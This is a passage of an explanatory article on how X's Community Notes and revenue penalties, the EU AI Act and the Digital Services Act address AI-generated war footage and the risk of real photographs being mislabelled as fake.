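X's main new measure during the war was to suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated conflict videos without saying so. This removes a reason to make fakes, but only for people who earn money through the programme. Enforcement depends on metadata, which people can remove, and on users rating a Community Note helpful, which is rare, according to Brookings.

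The penalty, as Brookings describes it, does not cover someone who falsely calls a real video AI-generated. X could even apply it to the person who posted the real video, if users approved a mistaken note and X relied on that note. If the penalty led to fewer fakes, it might indirectly make real footage easier to believe.

Community Notes can protect real images more directly, because users can write that a photograph is authentic and link to the evidence. X shows a note only when users who usually disagree rate it helpful. This should make it harder for one side to attach a note falsely calling a real image fake, though it can delay a correct note on a divisive picture.

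A system of volunteer-written notes is also hard to expand in a crisis. A company can move its own staff to an urgent subject, but it can't control how many volunteers take part or what they check. Brookings found that the share of notes rated helpful fell even as more notes mentioned AI. Volunteers may also lack good detection tools or trust bad ones too much.

### What European law protects

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. It also requires people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to visibly disclose it. Both transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. That period ended at the start of December.

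The duty to disclose does not apply to individuals acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, who may include many of the people who post AI-generated videos.

The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections and public security, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Official guidance makes clear that labeling is expected, although the act does not strictly require platforms to label every fake.

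In practice, platforms fail to label most deepfakes on high-risk subjects. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 of them by hand. Platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes the researchers identified in high-risk subjects. The sample was small, and the researchers could have misjudged some images, but platforms would have to label far more deepfakes before viewers could treat a missing label as a sign that footage is real.

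European rules offer real photographs one form of protection. Under the European Commission's July guidelines, ordinary edits such as cropping, colour adjustment and compression do not make a picture AI-manipulated, but adding or removing objects or changing a face does. A news photograph with corrected colours should therefore not need a deepfake label, while one with an artificially enlarged fire might.

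Neither the Digital Services Act nor its public guidance explains how platforms should handle the risk of mislabelling. A platform that follows the advice to label more deepfakes therefore has no specific instructions for protecting a real photograph that its system mistakes for one.
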